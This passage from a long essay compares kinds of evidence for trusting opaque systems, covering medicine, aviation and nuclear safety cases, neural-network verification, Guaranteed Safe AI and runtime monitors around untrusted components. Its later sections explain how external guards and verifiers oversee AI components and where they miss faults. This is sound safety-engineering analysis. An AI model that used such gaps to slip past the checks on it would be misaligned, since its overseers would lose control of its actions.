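Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations of how a program works. Suppose a second program explains the first program's diagnosis by highlighting the parts of a scan that influenced it. The doctor needs a reason to think the highlighting is faithful, and if the second program is also opaque, she has the same problem with it that she had with the first. This argument works against explanations from separate programs, but less well against a model simple enough for her to read directly.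 Durán and Jongsma would add transparency to the list of indicators because it helps reliability, though it is not enough by itself.

The theory requires the indicators to track reliability in the setting where the program will be used, and it has to say how reliable is reliable enough. Being right most of the time may be a reasonable standard for believing a diagnosis that a doctor will check, but it is far too low for a flight control computer. Durán and Jongsma also accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. If a reliable program warns that a premature baby may develop sepsis, one doctor may give antibiotics at once while another waits for symptoms to avoid side effects. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between belief and action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the argument compelling but still see reasons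 for fear. An authority that certifies a design is acting on a belief, and it decides what risks other people will bear.

The dispute is unresolved. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation methods against their critics. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against opaque programs that act autonomously, but not against all unexplained medical AI. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* concedes that explanations produced afterwards only approximate a program's reasoning, but maintains that they can make doctors and programs more accurate together. Researchers can test this claim in a trial that compares accuracy with and without the explanations, so this defence of explanation can also rest on evidence of behaviour.

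### Where engineering already accepts behaviour

Aircraft certification includes behavioural tests. American rules for large aeroplanes require the structure to carry one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without failing. The manufacturer may rely on calculation only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable, and must test all others. Engine makers also fire a bird into a running engine. For the largest engines, the bird weighs 3.65 kilograms. The engine may stop, but it must not burn uncontrollably or throw dangerous fragments through its casing.

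People find these tests persuasive partly because engineers know how to choose a severe case. The rules require the engine maker to aim the large bird at the most critical exposed point on the front blades, and someone has to work out where that point is.

Commercial microprocessors are a better example of accepting a design that assessors cannot follow. Avionics companies buy them from makers who design for much larger markets and rarely disclose the internal design. The applicant therefore cannot trace requirements through the chip, as DO-254 calls for when an applicant designs its own complex chip. Under the FAA's hardware guidance, the applicant instead reviews the maker's published list of known errors, defines how the equipment will use the chip, and verifies the chip in that use. For the most critical functions, it must also show that unused parts of the chip cannot disturb the parts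 in use. The software tests add evidence because they run on the same type of processor that will fly.

Two standards also allow an applicant to claim credit for past service, under certain conditions. DO-178C lists product service history among its alternative methods for software. IEC 61508 accepts a component as "proven in use" if it has a restricted, clearly specified function and documents show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely enough for the required safety grade.

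If 2,000 copies of an industrial controller have each run for 40,000 hours over five years, they have run for 80 million hours in total. Four reported failures in that time give a rate of one per 20 million hours.

- *Same version.* If the maker replaced the software after four years, only the last 16 million hours concern the current program. The applicant must analyse what changed before counting the rest.
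- *Same use.* If most copies ran pumps at a steady speed, their hours reveal little about a controller that must respond to sudden stops.
- *Reliable reporting.* If operators restarted the controller after most failures and reported only one in five, there were really twenty failures, and the true rate is one per 4 million hours.

If evidence of past behaviour counts only for the same use, certifiers still need some understanding of how a design works, because no two uses are identical and somebody must decide which differences matter. The Ariane 4 guidance software failed on Ariane 5 because the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a value too large for a 16-bit number. An engineer who knew about this limit could have predicted the failure, which no number of successful Ariane 4 launches would have revealed.

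### How far the analogy with medicines holds

A drug trial of three thousand patients samples the variation that matters, because each patient's body is different. Human biology will also be much the same next year, so the results should still apply. Doctors do have to allow for differences between trial patients and ordinary ones, who are often older or have other illnesses. By contrast, copies of a program differ only in the conditions they run in, and the maker may change the program next month.

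Medicine also tolerates much more harm than aviation does. A trial of 3,000 patients will include, on average, three cases of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, but it will probably miss a side effect that occurs in one in 100,000. Regulators accept this gap and watch for rare effects after approval. A cancer drug that killed one patient in 10,000 could still deserve approval if it saved many more. The disease makes that risk worth taking for the patient, but an aircraft passenger has no such reason to accept it. The Concorde target for an aircraft's systems amounts to less than one severe accident in five million two-hour flights, and the drug's risk per patient is 500 times as high.

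Doctors can also often limit the damage by reducing a dose or stopping treatment when a patient reacts badly, though they cannot undo a birth defect or a death. Harm from a drug usually emerges one patient at a time, so the regulator has a chance to withdraw the drug. By contrast, a fault in a flight control system may leave the crew only seconds to respond and can kill everyone on board.

The comparison with medicines therefore suits some machines much better than others. A program that reads retinal scans examines patients one by one, specialists can check its answers, and a doctor can repeat a doubtful scan. If it misses 5 per cent of cases, a trial with a thousand diseased eyes should find about fifty misses. But a flight control computer must have a failure rate too low for any trial of practical size to measure.

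## The case for requiring both kinds of evidence

Some philosophers of medicine and safety engineers think an assessor should ask for both mechanistic and behavioural evidence, because neither is normally enough by itself.

### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson argue in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that medicine bases its causal claims on evidence of both physical mechanisms and correlation. Darby and Williamson state the thesis in *Imaging technology and the philosophy of causality*: to establish that one thing causes another, a researcher normally needs evidence both that the first makes a difference to the second and that a mechanism links them.

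Requiring both kinds of evidence helps because each leaves room for particular errors. People with tobacco-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than others, but scrubbing their fingers would not protect them, since smoking causes both the stains and the cancer. Anyone who asks how a stain on the skin could harm the lungs will start to suspect this. A randomised trial also removes that kind of error, but its result can still mislead by chance. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici reported a trial on the records of 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections. He divided the records at random and had somebody pray for one group, four to ten years after the infections. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and chance would produce differences that large less than one time in twenty. Hospitals had good reason to ignore the result, because no known mechanism lets a prayer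 shorten a fever that ended years earlier.

Evidence of a mechanism can also mislead, because a real mechanism may not produce the expected benefit if other mechanisms in the body cancel its effect. Researchers learn the net effect only by measuring what happens to patients.

The word "normally" in the thesis allows exceptions, but a stricter version holds that neither kind of evidence is ever enough alone. Readings also differ over how much anyone must know about the mechanism. On the weaker reading, evidence that *some* mechanism exists is enough. Several large trials by separate teams can supply that evidence by making chance and bias unlikely explanations, so lithium would pass. The stronger reading requires somebody to know the main steps, which would rule out lithium and the other drugs that regulators have approved without a known mechanism. The weaker reading is easier to defend but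 adds little to a demand for good trials, while the stronger one would change what regulators do and cause some patients to lose useful drugs.

*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) goes further, arguing that the "mechanistic stance", on which a causal inference is justified only once somebody has identified the mechanism, is a bad method. It contrasts this with a "black box stance", on which epidemiologists can infer causes without worrying about mechanisms. Other critics accept that a causal claim needs at least one of the two kinds of evidence but deny that it needs both. The two kinds are also hard to separate, because biologists discover mechanisms largely by experiment. When they block a receptor and watch what changes, for instance, they are gathering behavioural evidence about a smaller part of the body. This overlap does little to weaken the practical argument, since an experiment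 on a receptor and a trial on patients can still go wrong in different ways.

### A plausible mechanism that killed patients

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard warning against trusting a mechanism. Heart attack survivors are more likely to die suddenly if they have frequent premature heartbeats. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors in the 1980s expected them to prevent deaths and prescribed them widely.

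The investigators first gave each patient the drugs openly. For the main comparison, they took patients whose premature beats a drug had suppressed and randomly assigned them to the drug or a dummy pill, without telling patients or doctors which. In 1989 they stopped the comparison for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died (8.3 per cent), against 26 of the 743 on the dummy pill (3.5 per cent). The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until the investigators stopped that too in 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine had died, against 3 of 660 who did not take it.

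The theory was right that the drugs would suppress the beats, and the investigators had confirmed this in the patients they enrolled. But suppressing the beats did not save lives, and the drugs could themselves provoke fatal rhythms. Doctors had good evidence for the first effect, but they had assumed the benefit and given too little weight to the second mechanism, which worked against it. The case therefore doesn't show that knowledge of mechanisms is worthless.

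EBM+, a programme that Russo, Williamson and several colleagues launched in the 2010s, is meant to expose such gaps. Its name refers to evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials highest and gives little weight to reasoning from mechanisms. Under EBM+, reviewers grade mechanistic evidence as carefully as they grade trials. They write out the proposed mechanism step by step, look for studies of each step, and search for gaps and for mechanisms that might counteract it. They grade the evidence for the mechanism and the evidence for the correlation separately, and the causal claim can rank no higher than the weaker of the two.

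Before the trial, this procedure would have given a high grade to the step "the heart drugs suppress premature beats" and a low grade to the step "suppressing those beats prevents death". Cardiologists already knew that the drugs provoked dangerous rhythms in some patients. But these steps are easier to grade correctly once the trial's result is known, and a panel that shared the common view in 1985 might have graded the second step too generously.

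### When nobody can run the trial

Some patients have a genetic fault so rare that a randomised trial is impossible. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, known publicly as KJ, whose liver lacked a working enzyme for clearing ammonia. They built a gene-editing drug to correct his particular mutation, so he was the only patient and there could be no control group.

In November 2025 two of the FDA's top regulators proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such treatments. It would cover individualised therapies where randomised trials are not feasible and the biological cause of the disease is known (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA leaders propose new ‘plausible mechanism’ pathway for bespoke medicines*). The FDA issued draft guidance on 23 February 2026 (Ropes & Gray, 2026, *Rare disease in focus at FDA*). The pathway would be a route to authorisation if the agency finalises it (Al-Faruque,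 2026, *FDA proposes plausible mechanism pathway for ultra-rare disease therapies*). In June 2026 the FDA's *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026) was still a draft, marked "Not for implementation".

The FDA's draft plausible mechanism framework requires more than a good theory. PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026) says the company must define the abnormality that causes the disease, show that the treatment targets it, demonstrate that the drug reached its target or made the intended edit, and compare the results with good records of how the disease progresses untreated. McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026) reports that the FDA insists this is not a new approval pathway and that existing legal standards still apply. Godfrey's *FDA leadership outlines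 plausible mechanism pathway for bespoke therapies* explains that, under the November proposal, patients must also improve in clinically meaningful ways. Success in several patients can then support approval of a platform from which the company makes further versions for other mutations.

The mechanism is safer to rely on here than it was for the heart drugs, for two reasons. First, the lack of the enzyme causes the disease, while the premature beats were a warning sign that might or might not have contributed to death. Second, the company has to examine the outcome as well as the edit, because a successful edit is only an intermediate step, as suppressing the beats was, and an editing drug might also cut the genome somewhere else.

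How strongly a good outcome supports a treatment depends on how the disease progresses without it. If almost every untreated child deteriorates by the age of two, three treated children who are thriving at four are strong evidence that the treatment works, but if the disease comes and goes, three good years may be luck. The proposal therefore keeps both kinds of evidence and lets a well-understood mechanism make up for a small number of patients.

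### Two-legged arguments in engineering

Safety engineers have developed the same idea, which they call multi-legged arguments. Each leg is a separate case for the same claim, with its own evidence and assumptions. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) considers the claim that the software in a protection system, which has to act only when something goes wrong, fails less than once in a thousand demands.

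The first leg is a test. If the software handles 4,603 demands without failing, an assessor can be 99 per cent confident in the claim. But that figure holds only if the test demands resemble the real ones. If she is only 99 per cent sure that they do, and cautiously treats the claim as false if they don't, her doubt about the claim doubles from 1 per cent to about 2. Further testing of the same kind can reduce only the original 1 per cent.

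The second leg is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The proof covers every demand, so it doesn't rely on the tests being typical. It does assume that the specification correctly states what the plant needs. A test judged against those needs could reveal a mistake in the specification, so each leg offers some protection against the other's weak point.

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate the benefit of combining testing with proof. In their example, an assessor gives the assumption behind each a 10 per cent chance of being false, and has done only enough testing for 90 per cent confidence even if the testing assumption is true. The tests alone justify 81 per cent confidence, and the proof alone justifies 90 per cent. If the two assumptions are independent, the tests and proof together justify 98.1 per cent.

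Engineers have paired lines of argument in several ways. A British defence standard suggested combining proof with statistical testing, much as in this example. Some safety cases combine evidence about the development process with direct examination of the product. In others, two teams assess the same evidence without communicating, which guards against a mistake by one team but not against bad evidence.

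Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that separate lines of evidence are often independent. An assessor who learns that the tests did not resemble real use has reason to think the engineers misunderstood the plant, and so to suspect the specification as well. Bloomfield and Littlewood also cite a study of physicists' estimates of constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists overstated the accuracy of these estimates, even though laboratories around the world were checking one another's work.

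### What a shared mistake costs

Suppose each of two legs has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound, and an assessor assumes that the claim is false if both are unsound. If the legs are independent, her doubt about the claim after seeing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

Now suppose that three of each leg's ten percentage points come from the same possible mistake, a wrong specification. The prover proved the program against it, and the tester used it to decide which outputs were right. There is a 3 per cent chance that this mistake exists and defeats both legs together. In the other 97 per cent of cases, each leg can still fail for its own reasons. To make up the remaining seven points, that must happen with probability 0.07 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 0.072. The joint doubt is then

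0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072² ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 per cent. This is still much better than 10 per cent, but it is three and a half times the figure for independent legs, and almost all of it comes from the specification.

The sum also suggests that spending money on an independent review of the specification would reduce doubt more here than improving both legs, although the review might look less rigorous. Halving the chance of a wrong specification cuts the joint doubt from 3.5 to 2 per cent. Halving the seven percentage points of doubt peculiar to each leg, by running more tests and checking the proof again, cuts it only to 3.1 per cent.

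### When good news lowers confidence

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model of the same kind of argument. One leg is testing, and the other is verifying the program against its specification. The testing leg depends on an "oracle", meaning whatever judges each test result right or wrong. The model allows for the specification and the oracle being wrong together.

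Adding a second kind of evidence usually reduces doubt. Under one set of beliefs, an assessor with either verification or testing alone has 12 per cent doubt that the system fails less than once in a thousand demands, and with both she has 4.5 per cent. Under another set, in which faults in the specification and oracle tend to occur together, her doubt is 12 per cent with verification alone, 7.4 per cent with testing alone and 6.2 per cent with both. If she had multiplied the separate doubts in this second case, as if they were independent, she would have got 0.9 per cent and understated her doubt nearly sevenfold.

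They also found beliefs under which a successful verification makes the assessor *less* confident. Their figures can be restated as counts out of a million projects that look the same to her at the start. In 328 of these, both the specification and the oracle are wrong. The table shows the rounded number of projects that remain after each check and how confident she should be in one that remains.

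| Checks passed | Projects remaining | Specification and oracle both wrong | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 328 | 80.0% |
| Verification only | 8,840 | 328 | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests only | 782,000 | 328 | 99.96% |
| Both | 8,820 | 328 | 96.7% |

The tests remove most of the dangerous systems, but the 328 projects remain because their oracles miss the failures. They are a tiny share of the 782,000 survivors. Verification then rejects nearly all the others, because most contain some fault, usually too slight to threaten the claim, and the model assumes that a check against a correct specification will almost always find it. The model also makes the cautious assumption that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, so all 328 pass again. They now make up almost 4 per cent of the remaining systems, and most of the 328 are dangerous.

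An assessor who believed these figures would be right to ask, after a successful verification, whether the specification was wrong, because a flawless program is so rare. But Littlewood and Wright found the example by a computer search for odd results, and they acknowledge that an expert is unlikely to hold some of the beliefs it assumes, such as being almost certain at the start that the specification is correct. They take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice. Their search found no case in which successful tests lowered confidence when added to a verification that had raised it. The example does show that an assessor cannot assume another favourable report will strengthen a case. She has to ask how likely the report would have been if the design were bad.

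Such models need numbers that nobody can measure well. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case cannot be reduced to a single measurement. They want assessors to also consider the arguments against the claim and the doubts that remain.

### British nuclear practice

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has made a two-legged argument its normal procedure for computer-based safety systems. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), calls the legs "production excellence" and "independent confidence-building".

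The operator must demonstrate production excellence by showing that the developers followed current standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. This is mostly process evidence. The second leg, independent confidence-building, requires people with no ties to the supplier to examine the finished software, preferably with different methods. They may use statistical tests and static analysis, which checks the code for faults without running it, so this leg contains both behavioural and mechanistic evidence. The British procedure separates the legs mainly by who does the work, which directly addresses the problem of shared mistakes. The independent team must also check that the specification is adequate, which was the source of most of the remaining doubt in the worked example.

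ONR also recognises that evidence in one leg can weaken the other. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator must correct them, go back through the production process to look for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system works. ONR may ask less of one leg when the other is stronger, "but both legs need to be sound".

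A system must pass about 46,000 statistical tests without a failure to support a claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that it fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. The testers must choose demands at random, in proportion to how often the plant will produce them, and start every test with the system in the same state. The guide warns that it can be hard to create an oracle, which judges whether each result is correct. The guide treats one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate anyone can currently justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system, however strong the two legs are.

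The operator of Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, used a two-legged argument for the software in its main protection system. The station needed its protection to fail less than once in ten million demands. No reliability claim for the software could come near that, so the case also relied on a second protection system built from simple hardware. A later safety report for the UK EPR reactor design (EDF Energy, 2012) applies the same two-legged argument to that reactor's software and includes statistical testing.

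ONR is revising the principles behind this procedure. It held a public consultation from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026).

The obvious objection to requiring both kinds of evidence is the cost. Bloomfield and Littlewood report that safety assurance took 100 person-years for the software of a safety system on the RER, the Paris commuter railway, which had about 20,000 lines. An applicant could reasonably ask whether spending the money on a larger test would increase confidence more than adding a second kind of evidence. No general answer follows from the models, because it depends on how much of the remaining doubt more testing could remove.

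A power station may want to buy an industrial sensor with a small computer inside, but static analysis is impossible if the maker will not release the code. ONR expects the operator to make reasonable efforts to get the code and, if it fails, to show that no reasonably practicable alternative exists. If ONR accepts that explanation, the sensor goes into service with less evidence in the second leg, and the assessor has to rely more on tests and on the maker's account of how it built the device.

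## The case for checking a proof or a monitor instead of the whole design

A power station that buys a sensor without its code can still protect a boiler against the sensor's mistakes. A spring-loaded relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the sensor reports, so an assessor who understands the valve can be confident that excess pressure will not burst the boiler. Similarly, finding a mathematical proof may take a team several years, but a small program can check every step, and the assessor needs to understand only that program and the statement it has checked. People who hold this position still rely on understanding, but only of something small enough to understand thoroughly.

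### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Adding two signed 16-bit numbers goes wrong when the total passes 32,767. A programmer can prove in one line that this will not happen if both inputs lie between 0 and 16,000, since their sum is then at most 32,000. That proof covers about 256 million pairs of inputs, so none of them need to be tested.

Proofs about real programs contain too many steps for people to check reliably. Engineers therefore write them in a formal language, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used this method to prove that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, which nobody needs to read. Someone must still read the specification and accept the assumptions, which in 2009 included a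 correct compiler and processor.

Trying to prove the spoiler software correct would have exposed its missing brackets, which four tests with full coverage did not. If an engineer had used a verification tool to try to prove that the spoilers never rise unless the crew has armed them, the tool would have returned a counterexample in which the wheels are turning but the spoilers are not armed. The tool would not have caught the problem on the flooded runway, where the software correctly follows a bad requirement.

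Aviation has let proofs replace some tests since December 2011, when the standards body RTCA published DO-333 alongside DO-178C. An applicant who uses DO-333 must write requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify every assumption. The method of analysis must also be *sound*, meaning it never reports a property as true when it might be false. A proof that a unit of code meets its detailed requirements can then replace the tests of that unit. Structural coverage analysis depends on those tests, so without them the applicant must find other ways to look for unrequired code and unintended flows of data. The applicant must still run some tests on the aircraft's own type of computer, because a proof about source code does not rule out a compiler error. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how Airbus replaced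 unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software.

### Theorems that nobody has followed

Mathematicians have begun to accept results on this basis. Many use Lean, a proof checker whose core is small enough for a specialist to read. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so a referee still has to check those. A mathematician can accept the formally proved theorems before any person has followed the argument.

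She still has to read the theorem's statement, which can be harder than it looks. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 is 0, and division so that dividing by zero gives 0. A statement that uses either operation carelessly may be true and correctly proved but differ from the claim its author intended.

Mathematicians work with terms that have exact definitions, but "this system prevents collisions" has no exact meaning until somebody has decided how aircraft move, how quickly pilots respond and how inaccurate the sensors are.

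### A collision-avoidance system that nobody wrote by hand

Airliners carry equipment that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the logic of the long-established system, TCAS II, by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory working for the FAA wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and set penalties, very high for a near collision and low for disturbing the crew. A computer then used *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the last moment to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

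Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. Ten seconds before the aircraft would meet, staying silent leaves a 5 per cent chance of a near collision, for an expected penalty of 500. An alert reduces the chance to 0.5 per cent, for an expected penalty of 10 + 50 = 60, so the system should alert. Twenty seconds before they would meet, an alert almost guarantees safety and has an expected penalty of 11. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft will diverge by themselves, waiting has an expected penalty of only 0.1 × 60 = 6, so the system should wait. If that chance is 70 per cent, the expected penalty for waiting rises to 18, and the system should alert at once.

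An engineer can follow each of these steps, but the real calculation produces a table of advice for so many situations that nobody can read it through and judge whether the advice is good. The FAA and the aviation industry therefore judged ACAS X largely on simulated encounters, which researchers generated from a statistical model of recorded radar tracks. If 1,000 of these encounters end in a near collision without the system and 100 with it, the system has removed nine-tenths of the risk. That conclusion holds for real traffic only if the simulated encounters resemble real ones.

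Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, proved which advice is safe under simplified equations of motion, then compared an early version of the system's table of advice with their theorem. In some cases the table's advice conflicted with the theorem. Designers could then examine those cases one by one without having to understand the rest of the table.

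The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, needs a table too large for much avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Each network has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft and five outputs that score the possible turns, and the system advises the turn with the lowest score. Because the networks only approximate the table, simulations of the table are not evidence about every answer the networks give.

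Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier called Reluplex and tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One property was that when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a stated value. Reluplex proved some properties and found counterexamples to others. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, whereas the 2025 competition allowed each tool 116 seconds per problem. A network with all ten properties could still lead an aircraft into a collision, because the properties describe single pieces of advice in selected situations, not the path that results from following them.

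### How a verifier handles a neural network

Each neuron in the ACAS Xu networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs, outputs the sum if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A much smaller network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two such neurons. The weighted sum is x in one neuron and −x in the other, and the network adds the two neurons' outputs. An engineer wants to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5.

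A *bound-propagation* verifier calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer of the network in turn. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier first finds that the total lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound to prove the property. It then considers two cases. If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0, and if x is negative, the first neuron outputs 0. The total is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for every x in the range, including values that tests would miss.

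Every split can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons could require 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers need ways to avoid checking nearly all of them. Reluplex is an *SMT solver*, which combines a logical search with a method for solving linear inequalities. It splits a neuron only when it cannot settle the question otherwise. NeuralSAT, which came second in the 2025 competition, also records combinations of neuron states that lead to a contradiction, so it can rule out other cases that contain them. The winner, α,β-CROWN, replaces simple ranges with tighter bounds made of straight lines and runs on graphics processors.

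These methods have made it worth trying to prove properties of much larger networks. The table lists some of the networks the 2025 organisers set, though the tools may not have succeeded on all of them.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools tried to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence keep the same class |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Properties of the turn advice |
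| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 leaves the image's class unchanged |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing between one and all 150,528 pixel values leaves the class unchanged |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. Analysing a very large network while one pixel value varies may be easier than analysing a small one while thousands vary. The two proposed transformers are also deliberately shallow and narrow so that the tools might be able to analyse them, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly. With the sentence classifiers, a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the tools analyse only the small network that takes those numbers as input. If the language model represents a harmful request as a harmless one, the proof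 will not reveal the mistake.

According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers still set out to compare scalability and speed in 2026. One entrant, NNV, includes a method that handles large networks better but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

Verifiers are also complicated programs with bugs. The organisers subtract 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They include a set of problems in which every property is false but the counterexamples are hard to find, so any claimed proof exposes a bug. In 2025 they also found that rounding could make the same network give different outputs for the same input on different hardware. An assessor who accepts a verifier's answer is therefore trusting much more than Lean's small core, unless the verifier also writes out its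 proof for a simple program to check.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar approach for AI systems in general. Developers would write a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The system can remain opaque, and the guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty.

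This could work in fields such as electricity supply, where engineers know the limits on voltage, generation and line flow and the equations behind them. One benchmark in the 2025 competition uses networks that predict settings for a power grid, and the tools try to prove that any breach of those limits stays within a tolerance. However, the benchmark's designers acknowledge that the changes in demand they use do not exactly match physical laws.

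Critics doubt that anyone could write an adequate world model for the dangers that most worry the proposal's supporters. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies to a model and not to the world, and that biology and human behaviour are too complex to model accurately enough for a strong guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call the proposal speculative. Supporters can answer that an explicit model lets reviewers find and correct bad assumptions that would stay hidden in an informal judgement. This answer works well for a power grid but less well for an assistant that advises millions of people, because whether its advice does harm depends on what they do with it.

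### Monitors around an opaque component

A runtime monitor needs less from a theory because it checks only the situation that has arisen. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes a widely used design called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the machine most of the time, while a simple, well-understood controller stands by. Switching logic hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

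For example, an opaque program flies a drone that must not cross a boundary. The drone's top speed is 15 metres per second, and the simple controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. Checking the position and switching controllers can take up to 0.3 seconds, during which the drone may travel another 4.5 metres. The monitor must therefore take over at least 27 metres from the boundary. Whoever sets that distance needs to know how well the drone brakes, but not why the program was flying towards the boundary. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs nearly 33 metres, and a monitor set at 27 will let it cross.

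ASTM F3269 applies this idea to aircraft with functions too complex for ordinary assurance. The standard describes a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around the complex function, and the applicant concentrates the rigorous work on these simpler parts. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites a similar recommendation from aviation's system-development guidance, that a level A system may combine a main channel developed to level C with a monitor developed to level A.

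Bloomfield and Rushby want the same approach for AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that testing is not sufficient and that engineers must know how a system works and how it fails. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about machine learning, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat each learned component as an untrusted black box and have a guard outside it check its behaviour. They consider aligning opaque systems, or making them reliably pursue what people intend, intractable. Their approach essentially keeps aviation's requirement for understanding, but applies it to the guard and the system around it instead of to every component.

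Their argument is strongest where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. For example, a conventional program can check that a delivery timetable never sends a lorry to two places at once, even if only an AI system could have found the timetable. The argument is weaker for general-purpose assistants because, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, it is hard even to specify what a correct answer would be for many of the tasks people give these assistants, and the checker would probably need AI as well.

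### A complex channel beside a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby show how much credit an assessor can give to a simple safeguard. Their work grew out of the difficulty of assessing Sizewell B's two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The main system, channel A, has about 100,000 lines of software and is too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The other, channel B, may be simple enough to be *perfect*, meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail when it has to shut the reactor down.

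The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, this cannot happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The system's probability of failure is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails *and* B is imperfect. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B's design, and it makes A neither more nor less likely to fail on a particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

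P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect)

If A fails once in 10,000 demands and B has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, the limit is 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. Of a hundred such plants, about 99 would have a perfect B and never suffer this kind of failure. The other would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, so the average over the hundred is at most one in a million. But the plant an assessor approves may be the exception, with a failure rate a hundred times the average.

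Multiplying by the probability that B *fails* would not work, because some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats A is more likely than usual to defeat B too. Experiments with separately written versions of the same program have shown this effect. Using the probability of *imperfection* avoids the problem because a perfect channel handles every demand, however hard.

The result depends on several conditions:

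- Either channel must be able to make the system safe by itself, and the two must share as little equipment as possible.
- Perfection must mean the absence of dangerous failures. A proof that B meets its written specification is evidence of this, but the specification may be wrong.
- B must have no known faults. If a test of the finished channel makes it fail even once, the claim of perfection is lost and the channel must be replaced in its entirety.
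- The assessor's doubts about A and B must be independent of each other. As with two-legged arguments, they may not be, since a failure of A in testing can make her doubt B as well.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term, C, for the probability of a mistake common to both channels, and suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value. This raises the limit in the example from one in a million to about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from C, so making either channel ten times better would hardly reduce the total.

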